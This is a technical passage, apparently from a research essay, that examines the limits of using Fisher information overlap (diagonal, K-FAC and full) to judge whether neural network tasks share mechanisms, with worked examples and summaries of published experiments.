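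Fisher alignment has no such property. Suppose two tasks share 10,000 weights whose gradients are always equal to one another, with a mean square of 1. Each task also has one private weight whose gradient has a mean square of 1,000 and is uncorrelated with the rest. The diagonal alignment is 10,000/(10,000 + 1,000²), or 0.01, because the private weights dominate the diagonals. The full alignment is 10,000²/(10,000² + 1,000²), or 0.99, because the full matrices also include the shared weights' off-diagonal entries, which are all 1 and together outweigh the private entries. The diagonal alignment determines the full alignment only when it is exactly zero, which is rare in real networks.

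### Protecting an old task

The examples show that off-diagonal entries can matter, but not that they do in networks trained in practice. Continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence, is one place to look for evidence, because an EWC-style penalty can use either the full Fisher matrix or its diagonal.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analyzed a linear network that learns two tasks. In each task, a small number N_s of hidden variables generates both the N_x inputs and the correct outputs. The input features of the two tasks have a correlation ρ_a and the readouts (the rules from hidden variables to outputs) a correlation ρ_b. Retention is 1 if the network still performs the first task perfectly after learning the second, and 0 if it is no better than before any training. Without a penalty, retention is

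1 − ρ_a²(ρ_a² − 2ρ_aρ_b + 1)

If familiar inputs require unrelated outputs (ρ_a = 1 and ρ_b = 0), this gives −1, so the network does worse at the first task than if it had learned nothing.

The full Fisher penalty penalizes only weight changes that alter the outputs on the old inputs. Retention is then 1 minus a term of order N_s/(N_x(1 − ρ_a²)), for any readout similarity and any penalty strength. Unless the two tasks have almost the same input features, the first task is almost fully retained, and the penalty doesn't reduce transfer from the first task to the second.

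The diagonal penalty is much less robust, because keeping only the diagonal turns a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one. With 30 hidden variables and 3,000 inputs, for example, the full penalty restricts only 30 directions for each output and leaves 2,970 free. The diagonal has 3,000 positive entries, so it restricts all 3,000 directions, and protecting the old task also interferes with learning the new one. Hiratani found that retention with the diagonal penalty depended on its strength and on the similarity of the tasks.

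In the same model, each diagonal Fisher entry is a sum of 30 squares of random numbers, each square with a mean of 1/30, so the entry is close to 1 for every weight on every task. Two tasks with unrelated features therefore have a diagonal Fisher alignment of about 0.94, even though their full Fisher alignment is about 0.01.

However, the diagonal did much better than the theory predicted when Hiratani trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on rearranged images of digits. A penalty based on a layer-by-layer approximation of the full matrix kept retention high over a wide range of strengths. The diagonal penalty came fairly close and did much better than a simple penalty on how far the weights moved. Hiratani tentatively suggests that few hidden units are active at once, so many diagonal entries are near zero and those weights remain free to change. If that is right, the diagonal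 is informative to the extent that tasks use different neurons, but becomes misleading as they spread different patterns over the same ones.

### Keeping some of the interactions

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, is a popular compromise between the diagonal and the full matrix. Since the gradient of the weight from input j to output i is the error signal eᵢ times the activation aⱼ, an entry of a layer's Fisher matrix is an average of four factors, E[eᵢeₖ aⱼaₗ]. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

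E[eᵢeₖ] · E[aⱼaₗ]

A Kronecker-factored approximation of a layer's Fisher matrix needs only one matrix for the error signals and one for the activations. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these two matrices together have two million entries, compared with 10¹² for the layer's full Fisher matrix and one million for its diagonal.

K-FAC keeps the correlations among a layer's activations and those among its error signals, but drops any relation between the two. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* that the factorization is exact for a single example. Over many examples it would be exact if activations and error signals were independent, which they usually aren't. K-FAC also drops every entry that relates weights in different layers. It has to be adapted for transformers,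 which apply the same weights at every position in a text, so that the gradient is a sum over positions. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023) derive two versions for such layers in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*.

K-FAC gets the first of the two worked examples right and the second one partly right:

| Fisher alignment | Diagonal | K-FAC | Full |
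|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference of two weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition and multiplication | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the multiplication task, the error signal at h₁ is x₂, because a unit change in h₁ changes the product by x₂. So the error signals are also inputs to the layer. K-FAC leaves out this connection and approximates the task's Fisher matrix as the identity, which overstates the alignment.

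Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) compared diagonal and K-FAC scores in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*. They wanted to teach Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 1,125 invented facts about a fictional world without making it worse at mathematics. They trained the model's base version on the facts, mixed with worked solutions to mathematical problems, and added the resulting weight change Δ to the finished model. Then they removed the parts of Δ that looked most harmful according to a Fisher matrix estimated from 1,858 of the model's own answers to mathematical problems.

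The diagonal method scores each weight separately, as FᵢᵢΔᵢ². The K-FAC method first rotates each weight matrix to line up with the eigenvectors of its activation and error matrices, then scores the change along each rotated axis. Removing the top 0.1 percent of the K-FAC directions left an accuracy of 99.5 percent on the new facts and 39.0 percent on three mathematics competitions. The diagonal method had to remove 1 percent of the weights to achieve the same result.

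The two-weight example suggests why. The change Δ = (1, −1) doesn't affect task A, but the diagonal gives each of its parts a score of 1. Removing either part leaves (1, 0) or (0, −1), both of which change the answer on task A, so working weight by weight can make a harmless update harmful. The comparison covers only one small model and one set of facts, but it is direct evidence that the sensitive directions of a trained language model don't line up with its individual weights.

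### When the approximation reverses the ranking

An approximation that works well for one task's sensitivities may still be poor for comparing tasks. Sweeney tested this for the output layer, where the exact alignment can feasibly be computed. The K-FAC version of alignment, which Sweeney calls the separable proxy, multiplies the alignment of the two tasks' activation matrices by the alignment of their error matrices.

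For ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, the proxy had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact alignment. For ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the correlation was −0.34, so ranking pairs by the proxy would have been worse than ranking them at random.

The sign depends on the relation between activations and errors that K-FAC drops. Sweeney divided the exact alignment by the proxy for each pair, a ratio that would be 1 if the factorization were exact. For ViT-B/16 the ratio ranged from 0.35 to 1.11 and was lowest where the proxy was highest, with a correlation of −0.85. For ResNet-50 the correlation between ratio and proxy was +0.88, so the dropped part happened to reinforce the ranking.

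The exact figure of −0.34 shouldn't be given too much weight, because each pair consisted of two networks trained on the same dataset, and the 40 pairs for ViT-B/16 came from only four datasets. In a cleaner test with artificial labels, Sweeney varied how many labels two tasks shared, and the proxy ranked the pairs correctly. However, it overestimated alignment in the middle of the range, giving 0.65 instead of 0.37 when three quarters of the labels were shared. Still, someone who computes only the proxy can't tell whether a new network will behave like the ResNet or like the ViT.

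Han and colleagues' K-FAC task-similarity score departs further from the exact alignment because it averages the activation part and the error part instead of multiplying them. If two tasks have identical activations but perpendicular error signals in a layer, their gradients there are always perpendicular, so their exact alignment is 0, while the averaged score would be 0.5.

### Interactions between layers

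Both the diagonal approximation and K-FAC omit the Fisher matrix's entries between layers. These entries are relevant to whether tasks share mechanisms because they reflect which weights are in use on the same examples.

For example, suppose a network has weights a and b in one layer and c and d in the next, all equal to 1. A fixed switch sends each input along a route through one weight from each layer, and the output is the product of those two weights. On task A, half the inputs go through a and c and half through b and d. On task B, half go through a and d and half through b and c. Each layer has the same Fisher matrix on both tasks, so the within-layer alignment is 1. The full alignment is 0.5, because the tasks pair the weights differently across layers.

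Sweeney gives an exact formula for how the two kinds of entries add up. Divide the weights into blocks, such as layers. Let D be the part of a Fisher matrix within the blocks and O the part between them, so that F = D + O. D and O occupy different positions in the matrix, so the dot product of F_A and F_B is simply the dot product of the D parts plus that of the O parts. Dividing by the lengths of the matrices gives

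alignment(F) = w_D · alignment(D) + w_O · alignment(O)

where w_D = ‖D_A‖‖D_B‖ / (‖F_A‖‖F_B‖), and w_O is the same expression with O in place of D in the numerator.

This holds for any division into blocks. If every block is a single weight, alignment(D) is the diagonal score, and the formula shows what that score leaves out. In both worked examples, w_D and w_O are one half and alignment(D) is 1. For the sum and difference, alignment(O) is −1, so the total is 0. For addition and multiplication, alignment(O) is 0, so the total is 0.5.

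Sweeney measured the two parts in real networks. In ViT-B/16, divided into 14 blocks, the entries between blocks were about 2.75 times as large in total as those within blocks. This puts about 0.88 of the full alignment's weight (w_O) in entries that K-FAC ignores. The full alignment still differed from the within-block alignment by only 0.08 on average, because the entries between blocks were aligned to nearly the same degree as those within them.

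The diagonal approximation worked less well for language models. Sweeney treated the subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, as tasks and estimated the alignments from a sample of each model's weights.

| Model | Average gap between full and within-block alignment |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 |
| Eight models with 67 to 72 billion weights | 0.16 to 0.46 |

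Sweeney considers the within-block alignment a reliable substitute because the gaps stay close to a theoretical limit. But that limit follows from the formula and holds for any matrices, as Sweeney acknowledges, and it can be large. A gap of 0.33 is a third of the range of possible scores. If the gap were the same for every pair of tasks, it wouldn't affect their order, but we can't tell from an average whether it is. These gaps also measure only the effect of going from the full matrix to whole blocks, while the diagonal approximation also discards the off-diagonal entries within each block.

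### "It works well enough"

The diagonal was less precise than K-FAC but still useful for engineering. In Sweeney's test with 100 text domains, choosing training data by the cosine between diagonals picked the best of 24 sources 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an estimate that includes the off-diagonal entries and 4 percent for guessing. The estimate with off-diagonal entries ranked the other candidates better, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.34, but the difference is negligible for choosing one source. Wu and colleagues also found that removing weights by their diagonal scores gave a better combination of new facts and old skills than merging without any removal.

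For these purposes the reply is convincing. An engineer choosing a source only needs to rank the candidates correctly, and errors that affect all of them alike don't change the ranking. Engineers also tune the strength of a penalty or the share of weights to remove until the results are good, which can make up for some of the approximation's errors. If the diagonal misleads them, they will see the model's accuracy drop.

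None of this makes it safe to infer shared mechanisms from the diagonal. If someone wrongly concludes from a diagonal overlap of 0.8 that two tasks share a computation, no drop in accuracy will reveal the mistake. The approximation's errors are also likely to matter here, because the diagonal fails worst in superposition, which a claim about shared mechanisms has to rule out.

Computational demands are a weaker reason to use only the diagonal than they used to be, because Sweeney's method estimates the dot product of the full matrices without storing them. The method uses two random lists, r and r′, each with a +1 or −1 for every weight. It averages (r·g)(r′·g) over the examples of each task, then multiplies task A's average by task B's. Since the average of (r·g_A)(r·g_B) over random signs is g_A·g_B, and the same holds for r′, the expected product is E[(g_A·g_B)²], which includes all the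 off-diagonal terms.

One pair of lists gives a very noisy estimate, so Sweeney uses 4,096 pairs. For layers inside ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, the estimated ranking of task pairs had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the exact ranking. For the output layer of ViT-B/16, the correlation was only 0.79. Computing this estimate alongside the diagonal would at least reveal cases like the sum and difference.

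## Degenerate directions and weights that seem not to matter

A weight can be essential to a task and still have a Fisher entry close to zero. Premise P1 holds that a task depends on any weight with a large entry, but the converse, that a task doesn't use weights with small entries, is therefore false. Many uses of Fisher overlap need the converse as well as P1. EWC relies on it when it leaves weights with small entries free to learn the next task, and so does anyone who takes a low overlap to mean that two tasks use separate parts of the network.

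### Directions that leave the outputs unchanged

Large networks have many degenerate directions, along which the weights can change with little or no effect on the outputs for a task. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of these directions.

One source of degenerate directions is linear dependence between the activations in a layer. If two neurons always have the same activation a on a task, they contribute w₁a + w₂a to a neuron in the next layer. Raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 then doesn't change the network's output on that task.

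Gradients backpropagated from the output can also be linearly dependent. Suppose two neurons compute h₁ = u₁x and h₂ = u₂x, and the rest of the network uses only their sum. The output then depends only on u₁ + u₂, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount again leaves the output unchanged.

Degeneracy also arises when two ReLUs fire on exactly the same inputs. Suppose they produce x₁ and x₂ when on, and contribute v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ to the output. If the first unit produces x₁ + 0.1x₂ instead, subtracting 0.1v₁ from v₂ cancels the change. A group of k such units can have up to k² free directions, k of which are rescalings of single units.

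In all three cases, the weights can still be in use. In the first example, with a = 1 and w₁ = w₂ = 5, sensitivity along the direction (1, −1) is zero, but the two weights produce the whole output of 10. With squared loss, each weight has a Fisher entry of 1, so the diagonal Fisher doesn't reveal this kind of degeneracy.

The free directions also depend on the task. One neuron might respond to capital letters and another to the beginnings of sentences. On texts without names or abbreviations, the two always have the same activation, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. But on texts full of names their activations differ, so each weight matters separately.

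### What second-order measures miss

The Fisher matrix predicts the effect of a change from the quadratic term alone. Bushnaq and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a loss that has a single weight:

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

Consider the loss c²w² + w⁴, which has its minimum at w = 0, and let c be small, say 0.01. Matching the quadratic term to ½Fw² gives F = 2c² = 0.0002. At w = 0.1, the quadratic term predicts a loss of 0.000001, but the loss is 0.000101. At w = 1, it predicts 0.0001, but the loss is 1.0001. The quadratic term is larger than the quartic term only while |w| is below c.

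Products of weights can produce such a loss. If the output is uvx and both u and v are zero, the output's gradient with respect to each weight is zero because the other weight is zero, so the Fisher matrix is zero. But changing both weights by d changes the output by d²x, and the squared error grows as d⁴.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such cases, replaces the quadratic approximation with a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a complexity measure for neural networks. For a loss of w², the interval of acceptable weights has length 2√ε, so λ is ½. For w⁴ the length is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼, while a completely free direction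 adds nothing to λ. If N_free of a network's N directions are free and the loss is quadratic in the others, then

λ = ½(N − N_free)

Twice the coefficient therefore counts the effective number of weights, with a quartic direction counting as half a weight.

For c²w² + w⁴, the exponent is about ¼ when ε is well above c⁴ and about ½ when ε is well below it. (The paper gives the crossover as c^¼, which seems to be a slip, since the two terms both equal c⁴ at w = c.) Standard theory takes the limit as ε goes to zero, but Bushnaq and colleagues propose stopping at a value of ε that represents differences too small to matter. They also replace the training loss with the squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original's, because networks with different outputs but equal average loss would otherwise count as equivalent.

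*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) compares this count with the rank of the Hessian in two simple kinds of linear model. The rank never exceeded 2λ. It was lower at one of the points because λ also includes dependence above second order, which the Hessian doesn't capture.

The coefficient is hard to compute for large networks, and sampling estimates can have large errors. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) compares such estimates with exact values for small polynomial networks. In one series, the estimates were 9.7 percent too low for one layer and 75.2 percent too low for five.

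Counting sensitive directions also doesn't identify what a network computes. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 5. An ordinary network had 100 independent directions that changed its predictions, as many as a lookup table with a separate entry for every sum. A network whose design forced it to use one rule for all sums had only 4. However, the ordinary network already had 100 such directions before training, so the count reflected what its design allowed rather than what it had learned.

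Higher-order terms also matter when two tasks have zero Fisher overlap at the start of training, so that overlap can predict only the first steps. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyze fine-tuning that begins in directions to which a model's safety behaviour is insensitive. They prove that the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path towards sensitive directions. Under their conditions, movement in the sensitive directions initially grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage to safety behaviour at least as fast as the fourth power. The proof assumes that the new task's curvature is coupled to the sensitive directions and that the original model is already optimal for the safety behaviour, so it doesn't show that every fine-tuning run goes this way.

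### Confident predictions

A task that the network has mastered can have almost no Fisher information. The table compares the one-weight model's Fisher information, p(1 − p) at x = 1, with the effect of setting the weight to zero, which returns the probability to 0.5.

| Weight w | Probability p | Fisher information | KL divergence after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
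| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

The Fisher information ranks the three cases in the reverse order of how much the weight contributes. It is highest when the weight is zero and contributes nothing, and lowest when the weight makes the model almost certain of its answer. The last two rows use the same mechanism, multiplying the input by w. A small change to w has little effect at p = 0.999 only because the prediction has a wide margin.

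The empirical Fisher shrinks even faster. With the correct label, it is (1 − p)², or one millionth at p = 0.999. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) derives the general result that an example on which the model's error is ε contributes an amount of order ε² to the empirical Fisher, although later training can still make the model forget the example.

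Dividing each Fisher matrix by its trace doesn't solve this, because the model's confidence varies between examples. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.999 on 99 percent of a task's examples and 0.5 on the rest. If the gradients of its log-odds are equally large on all examples, the remaining 1 percent supply 72 percent of the Fisher information. Achille and colleagues note that examples near the decision boundary contribute most to a Task2Vec list. The overlap between two mastered tasks may therefore mostly reflect the few examples on which the model is least confident, and the model might not use its usual mechanism on those.

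The problem can reduce EWC's accuracy. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) reverse the signs of the model's output scores when computing the Fisher entries, so that a confident correct prediction produces a large gradient instead of a tiny one. They trained a network on 50 classes of photographs, then on five more groups of ten classes each. Final accuracy over all 100 classes was 11.4 percent with ordinary EWC and 66.2 percent with the correction.

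Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient with respect to the outputs. In a comparison that tuned each method's settings on separate data, this raised accuracy over EWC by only 2.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Liu and Chang's gain was much larger, but the datasets differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. If all the Fisher entries are tiny, an EWC penalty of ordinary strength protects almost nothing, so some of Liu and Chang's gain may come from a stronger penalty.

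### Directions that few examples need

The Fisher matrix averages over examples, so a direction that matters for only one example in a thousand gets a thousandth of the value it would have if it mattered equally for all of them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what such directions do in a language model with 7 billion weights. They estimated the Fisher matrix of its MLP blocks with K-FAC, using about 20 million tokens of text. Then they removed the directions with the lowest values from three layers and measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

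| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text word for word | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied source | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The damage could be very specific. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260.

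The directions that seemed unimportant on average were clearly in use. That average came from general text, and a Fisher matrix computed only on arithmetic might have given the same directions high values. However, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found a similar effect when the average did include the affected examples. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to 50,000 ordinary photographs and trained a small image classifier until it got every training example right. They then computed the exact Fisher matrix for each layer on all 50,500 images. When they kept only the 45 most sensitive directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right.

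In the last layer, however, keeping more directions raised accuracy on the photographs and the noise images together. A low Fisher value is therefore not a reliable sign of memorization either.

### Parts that compensate for one another

A mechanism can also have zero Fisher sensitivity because it is redundant. Suppose a network outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b come from two different parts of the network and both equal 1. A small change to either value has no effect on the output, so the weights that produce them have Fisher entries of zero. Removing one part leaves the output at 1, but removing both takes it to 0.

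*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that models also compensate, though imperfectly, for the loss of many individual attention heads in later layers.

Fisher information depends on whether the backup responds to small changes or switches on only after a part has failed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured the response of 81 later neurons and other directions, selected for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity. Of these, 52 opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength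 and 16 reinforced it. The opposition was already present in the undamaged model, so reducing the main signal weakened it rather than switching on a backup.

A proportional response like this would also lower Fisher entries. Suppose a main neuron contributes wx to the output and a later one cancels 80 percent of it, leaving 0.2wx. The gradient for w is then a fifth of what it would be without the cancellation, and the Fisher entry for w is 4 percent as large, even though the main neuron determines the answer in both cases.

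### The test on Atari agents

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the converse of P1 directly. They trained an agent on a single Atari game, added random noise to its weights, and measured its score over ten full games, drawing new noise at every time step. They compared three kinds of noise:

- uniform noise, which affects all weights equally
- noise shaped by the inverse of the diagonal Fisher, which is larger for weights with smaller entries
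- noise confined to weights with an estimated Fisher entry of zero

The agent always tolerated the inverse-Fisher noise better than the uniform noise, so the Fisher entries contained information about importance. But noise confined to weights with zero entries hurt as much as the inverse-Fisher noise, when it should have been harmless. The researchers saw the same pattern in every game they tried.

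The missing off-diagonal entries can't explain this result. If a weight's diagonal entry is exactly zero, the weight's gradient is zero on every example, so all its off-diagonal entries are zero too. The remaining possible explanations are the sample and the size of the noise. For their Atari agents, Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated the Fisher diagonal from 100 batches of 32 game experiences. A weight that matters only in a situation missing from those 3,200 experiences would get an entry of zero. Noise can also activate inactive neurons. If a ReLU's input is −0.01 throughout the sample, its incoming weights have Fisher entries of zero, but a change that adds 0.02 to the input activates it.

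### Why many weights in language models have small entries

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, explain small entries by looking at how a language model chooses its next token. The model gives each candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so a weight affects the prediction only if it moves some logits more than others. For one position in a text, the Fisher entry is

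fᵢ = Var(∂zₐ/∂θᵢ)

where zₐ is the logit of token a and the variance weights each token by its probability.

Their example is the phrase "She drank a cup of". Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.60, "coffee" 0.39, and all other words 0.01 combined. A weight that raises the logits of both "tea" and "coffee" by 2 per unit has a Fisher entry of 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04. A weight that raises only the logit of "tea" by the same amount has an entry of 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96. The weight with the smaller entry may be the reason the two drinks get nearly all the probability. Its entry is small because so little probability is left for other words.

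To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the variance with every token in the vocabulary equally likely. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the real entries averaged 16 percent of this reference value, and after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics they averaged 4 percent. Such low ratios would be expected if likely tokens respond alike to most weights, but also if there is usually just one likely token. The variance is half the average squared difference in sensitivity between two tokens drawn at random, which is zero whenever both draws give the same token. If that happened 84 percent of the time, the ratio would be 16 percent even if similar tokens had unrelated sensitivities. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the model's confidence in a single token.

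The same paper proves that a weight's expected gradient is at most √Fᵢ times a factor that depends on the training signal, so weights with small entries tend to receive small gradients. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest initial entries, the model achieved 85 percent of the improvement from training all the weights. With 5 percent of the weights, it achieved 99 percent. The model still used the other weights, which the researchers froze at their old values instead of deleting, so the result does not show that those weights are dispensable.

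### When shared insensitivity counts as similarity

Small entries can also make unrelated tasks look similar. Suppose a model has six weights. Two matter only for task A, two only for task B, and two for both, with Fisher entries of 1 wherever a weight matters and 0 elsewhere. The ratios in the Task2Vec cosine are then (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for task A and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) for task B. Their dot product is 0.5 and each has a squared length of 2.5, so the cosine is 0.2.

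Adding 100 weights that neither task uses raises the cosine, as in the three-weight example. Achille and colleagues compute their Fisher entries with a regularized method that pulls every entry towards the same positive value, so each unused weight has a ratio of 0.5 on both tasks. These weights add 25 to the dot product and to each squared length, so the cosine becomes 25.5/27.5, or 0.93. The EWC overlap stays at about 0.5.

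Without the two shared weights, the cosine would still be 0.93. The padding can even reverse a ranking. Consider two pairs of tasks in a network with 106 weights:

| | Weights each task uses | Weights both tasks use | EWC overlap | Task2Vec cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Broad tasks | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The narrow tasks have nothing in common except the weights they don't use.

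This problem gets worse as the model becomes more confident. In the six-weight example, if the model masters both tasks, the entries of 1 might fall to 0.001. If regularization then adds 0.01 to every entry, the two lists become nearly constant, and their cosine rises from 0.2 to 0.997.

A score that doesn't depend on coordinates can still produce such artefacts. Any such score must use the generalized eigenvalues, the ratios between the two tasks' sensitivities, and these are undefined in directions that both tasks ignore. If F_A d and F_B d are both zero, the equation F_A d = λF_B d holds for every λ. Adding the same small constant to the diagonal of both matrices makes λ equal to 1, as if the tasks shared the direction equally. Estimates are rarely exactly zero in practice, but sampling noise might give sensitivities of 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁹, and their ratio would count as much as one between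 two large, well-measured values.

Removing the dependence on scale therefore makes the problem worse, because it hides the fact that both sensitivities are tiny. Leaving out every direction below some threshold could help, but the result would then depend on the coordinates again. In the three-unit example, a threshold of 0.1 would keep both weights of the shared unit in the original network but discard one of them after rescaling by 10. Researchers could try a wide range of thresholds and see whether the same pairs of tasks rank highest.

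Wiest ran into the same difficulty with individual examples. Dividing an example's contribution by the size of its gradient gives well-fitted examples more influence, but the result is 0/0 when the gradient is zero. His method adds a small constant to the denominator, so examples that the model fits perfectly contribute nothing.

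## Activation-level evidence of sharing

Activations are closer to mechanisms than weights are, because they record what the network computes on each input. For the output layer, how Fisher overlap depends on activations can be worked out exactly. Tasks can have high Fisher overlap there without similar activations, or the reverse, so neither measure can be used to confirm the other.

### An activation factor, an error factor and a coupling term

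In a linear layer z = Wa, the gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is the error signal eᵢ times the activation aⱼ, because zᵢ changes by aⱼ per unit change in the weight. In the output layer of a language model, eᵢ is the predicted probability of word i, minus 1 if that word is correct. For example, if "tea" is correct and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, its error is −0.4.

Now take one example from task A, with activations a and errors e, and one from task B, with a′ and e′. Summing over all the weights in the layer gives

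g·g′ = Σᵢⱼ eᵢaⱼ e′ᵢa′ⱼ = (a·a′)(e·e′)

The dot product of the two Fisher matrices is the average of this squared:

tr(F_A F_B) = E[(a·a′)²(e·e′)²]

If activations and errors were independent within each task, this would equal E[(a·a′)²] times E[(e·e′)²]. The first of these averages is the dot product of the tasks' activation matrices, E[aaᵀ], and the other is the dot product of their error matrices, E[eeᵀ]. After normalizing, Sweeney writes the Fisher alignment of the output layer as

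alignment = S_a · S_e · ρ

S_a is the cosine between the activation matrices and S_e the cosine between the error matrices. The coupling term ρ is the alignment divided by S_a · S_e, which makes the equation exact. (Leaving out ρ gives the separable proxy that ranked the ViT pairs the wrong way round.)

For example, suppose an output layer has two inputs and two outputs and trains with squared loss. On each example, one input has an activation of 1 and the other 0, and one output is wrong by 1 while the other is right. On task A, input 1 occurs with an error in output 1 half the time, and input 2 with an error in output 2 the other half. Here is how three other tasks compare with it:

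| Task compared with A | S_a | S_e | ρ | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations, but in 80 and 20 percent of examples | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Both inputs equally common, but output 1 always wrong | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Input 1 with an error in output 2, and input 2 with an error in output 1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both tasks have the same activations and the same errors, with the same frequencies, but pair them differently. Training on one task therefore changes two of the four weights, and training on the other changes the remaining two. Comparing the activations and the errors separately would suggest a perfect match.

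Coupling was also strong in Sweeney's test with artificial labels, where ρ was 0.57 when two tasks shared three quarters of their labels, compared with 1 when they shared none.

### Identical activations, orthogonal updates

Sweeney's non-identifiability theorem states that no score computed from activations alone can determine the Fisher alignment of the output layer. One kind of example is enough to prove this. Suppose a network receives the same photographs on two tasks. Task A is to classify each photograph as "cat" or "dog", and task B is to classify it as "indoors" or "outdoors". The output layer has a row of weights for each of the four answers, and the softmax on each task covers only that task's two answers.

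The errors on task A are then zero for "indoors" and "outdoors", and the errors on task B are zero for "cat" and "dog". So e·e′ = 0 for every pair of examples from A and B, and the alignment between the tasks is 0. But the activations are identical, so any activation-based similarity score is the same for A and B as for A and itself, even though A's alignment with itself is 1. This holds whether the labels come from the dataset or from the model's predictions, because both are limited to each task's allowed answers.

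The theorem covers only the output layer, and the tasks need a common set of outputs, such as a shared vocabulary, for e·e′ to have a meaning. The exact zero also depends on restricting the softmax. A language model normally spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. If its predictions are p and the correct words on the two tasks are y and y′, then

e·e′ = Σp² − p_y − p_y′

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "true" 0.02, with the rest spread thinly over other words. The squared cosine between the errors for "yes" and "true" is then 0.06, so the two updates are nearly orthogonal.

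Earlier layers can behave differently because they receive the errors through the output weights, as Wᵀe. If the output layer separates "yes" from "no" along the same direction as "true" from "false", two errors with no words in common become the same error in the preceding layer. With restricted answers and identical inputs, two tasks could have an alignment of 0 in the output layer and 1 in the layer before it.

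Sweeney's test with changed answer words shows the effect in Llama-3.1-8B. It used three datasets of questions about short texts, and every prompt ended with "The answer is". A language model's activations at any position depend only on the text up to that position, so each prompt's activations were the same for all six sets of answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False".

Each set had five others to train on, and activation similarity picked the best one 20 percent of the time, the rate expected from random choice. Fisher alignment picked the best one 66.7 percent of the time, or in 36 of 54 choices if each set was the target once in each of the nine runs. Its choices produced 95.7 percent of the improvement that the best choices would have produced.

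The network performs the same computation for all six sets, as it does for the two opposite labelings, and the identical activations correctly reflect this. A low Fisher alignment here would therefore not be evidence that the model processes the question differently.

Conversely, two tasks can have high Fisher alignment but very different activations. Suppose each task has its own activation pattern on 90 percent of its examples, where the model's errors are almost zero. On the remaining 10 percent, both tasks have a third pattern and the same error. If the three patterns are perpendicular and equally long, S_a is 0.1²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.01, while the Fisher alignment is almost 1. The coupling term, which is about 82, accounts for the difference.

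### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers often compare the activations of two networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations in two matrices, Z_A and Z_B, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. After subtracting the mean from every column, they compute

CKA = ‖Z_AᵀZ_B‖² / (‖Z_AᵀZ_A‖ ‖Z_BᵀZ_B‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. This equals the cosine between two tables that list the dot product of every pair of inputs, one table for each network. CKA is therefore high if both networks place the same inputs close together, even if their neurons don't correspond. It is exactly 1 if one network's activations are a rotated or uniformly scaled version of the other's.

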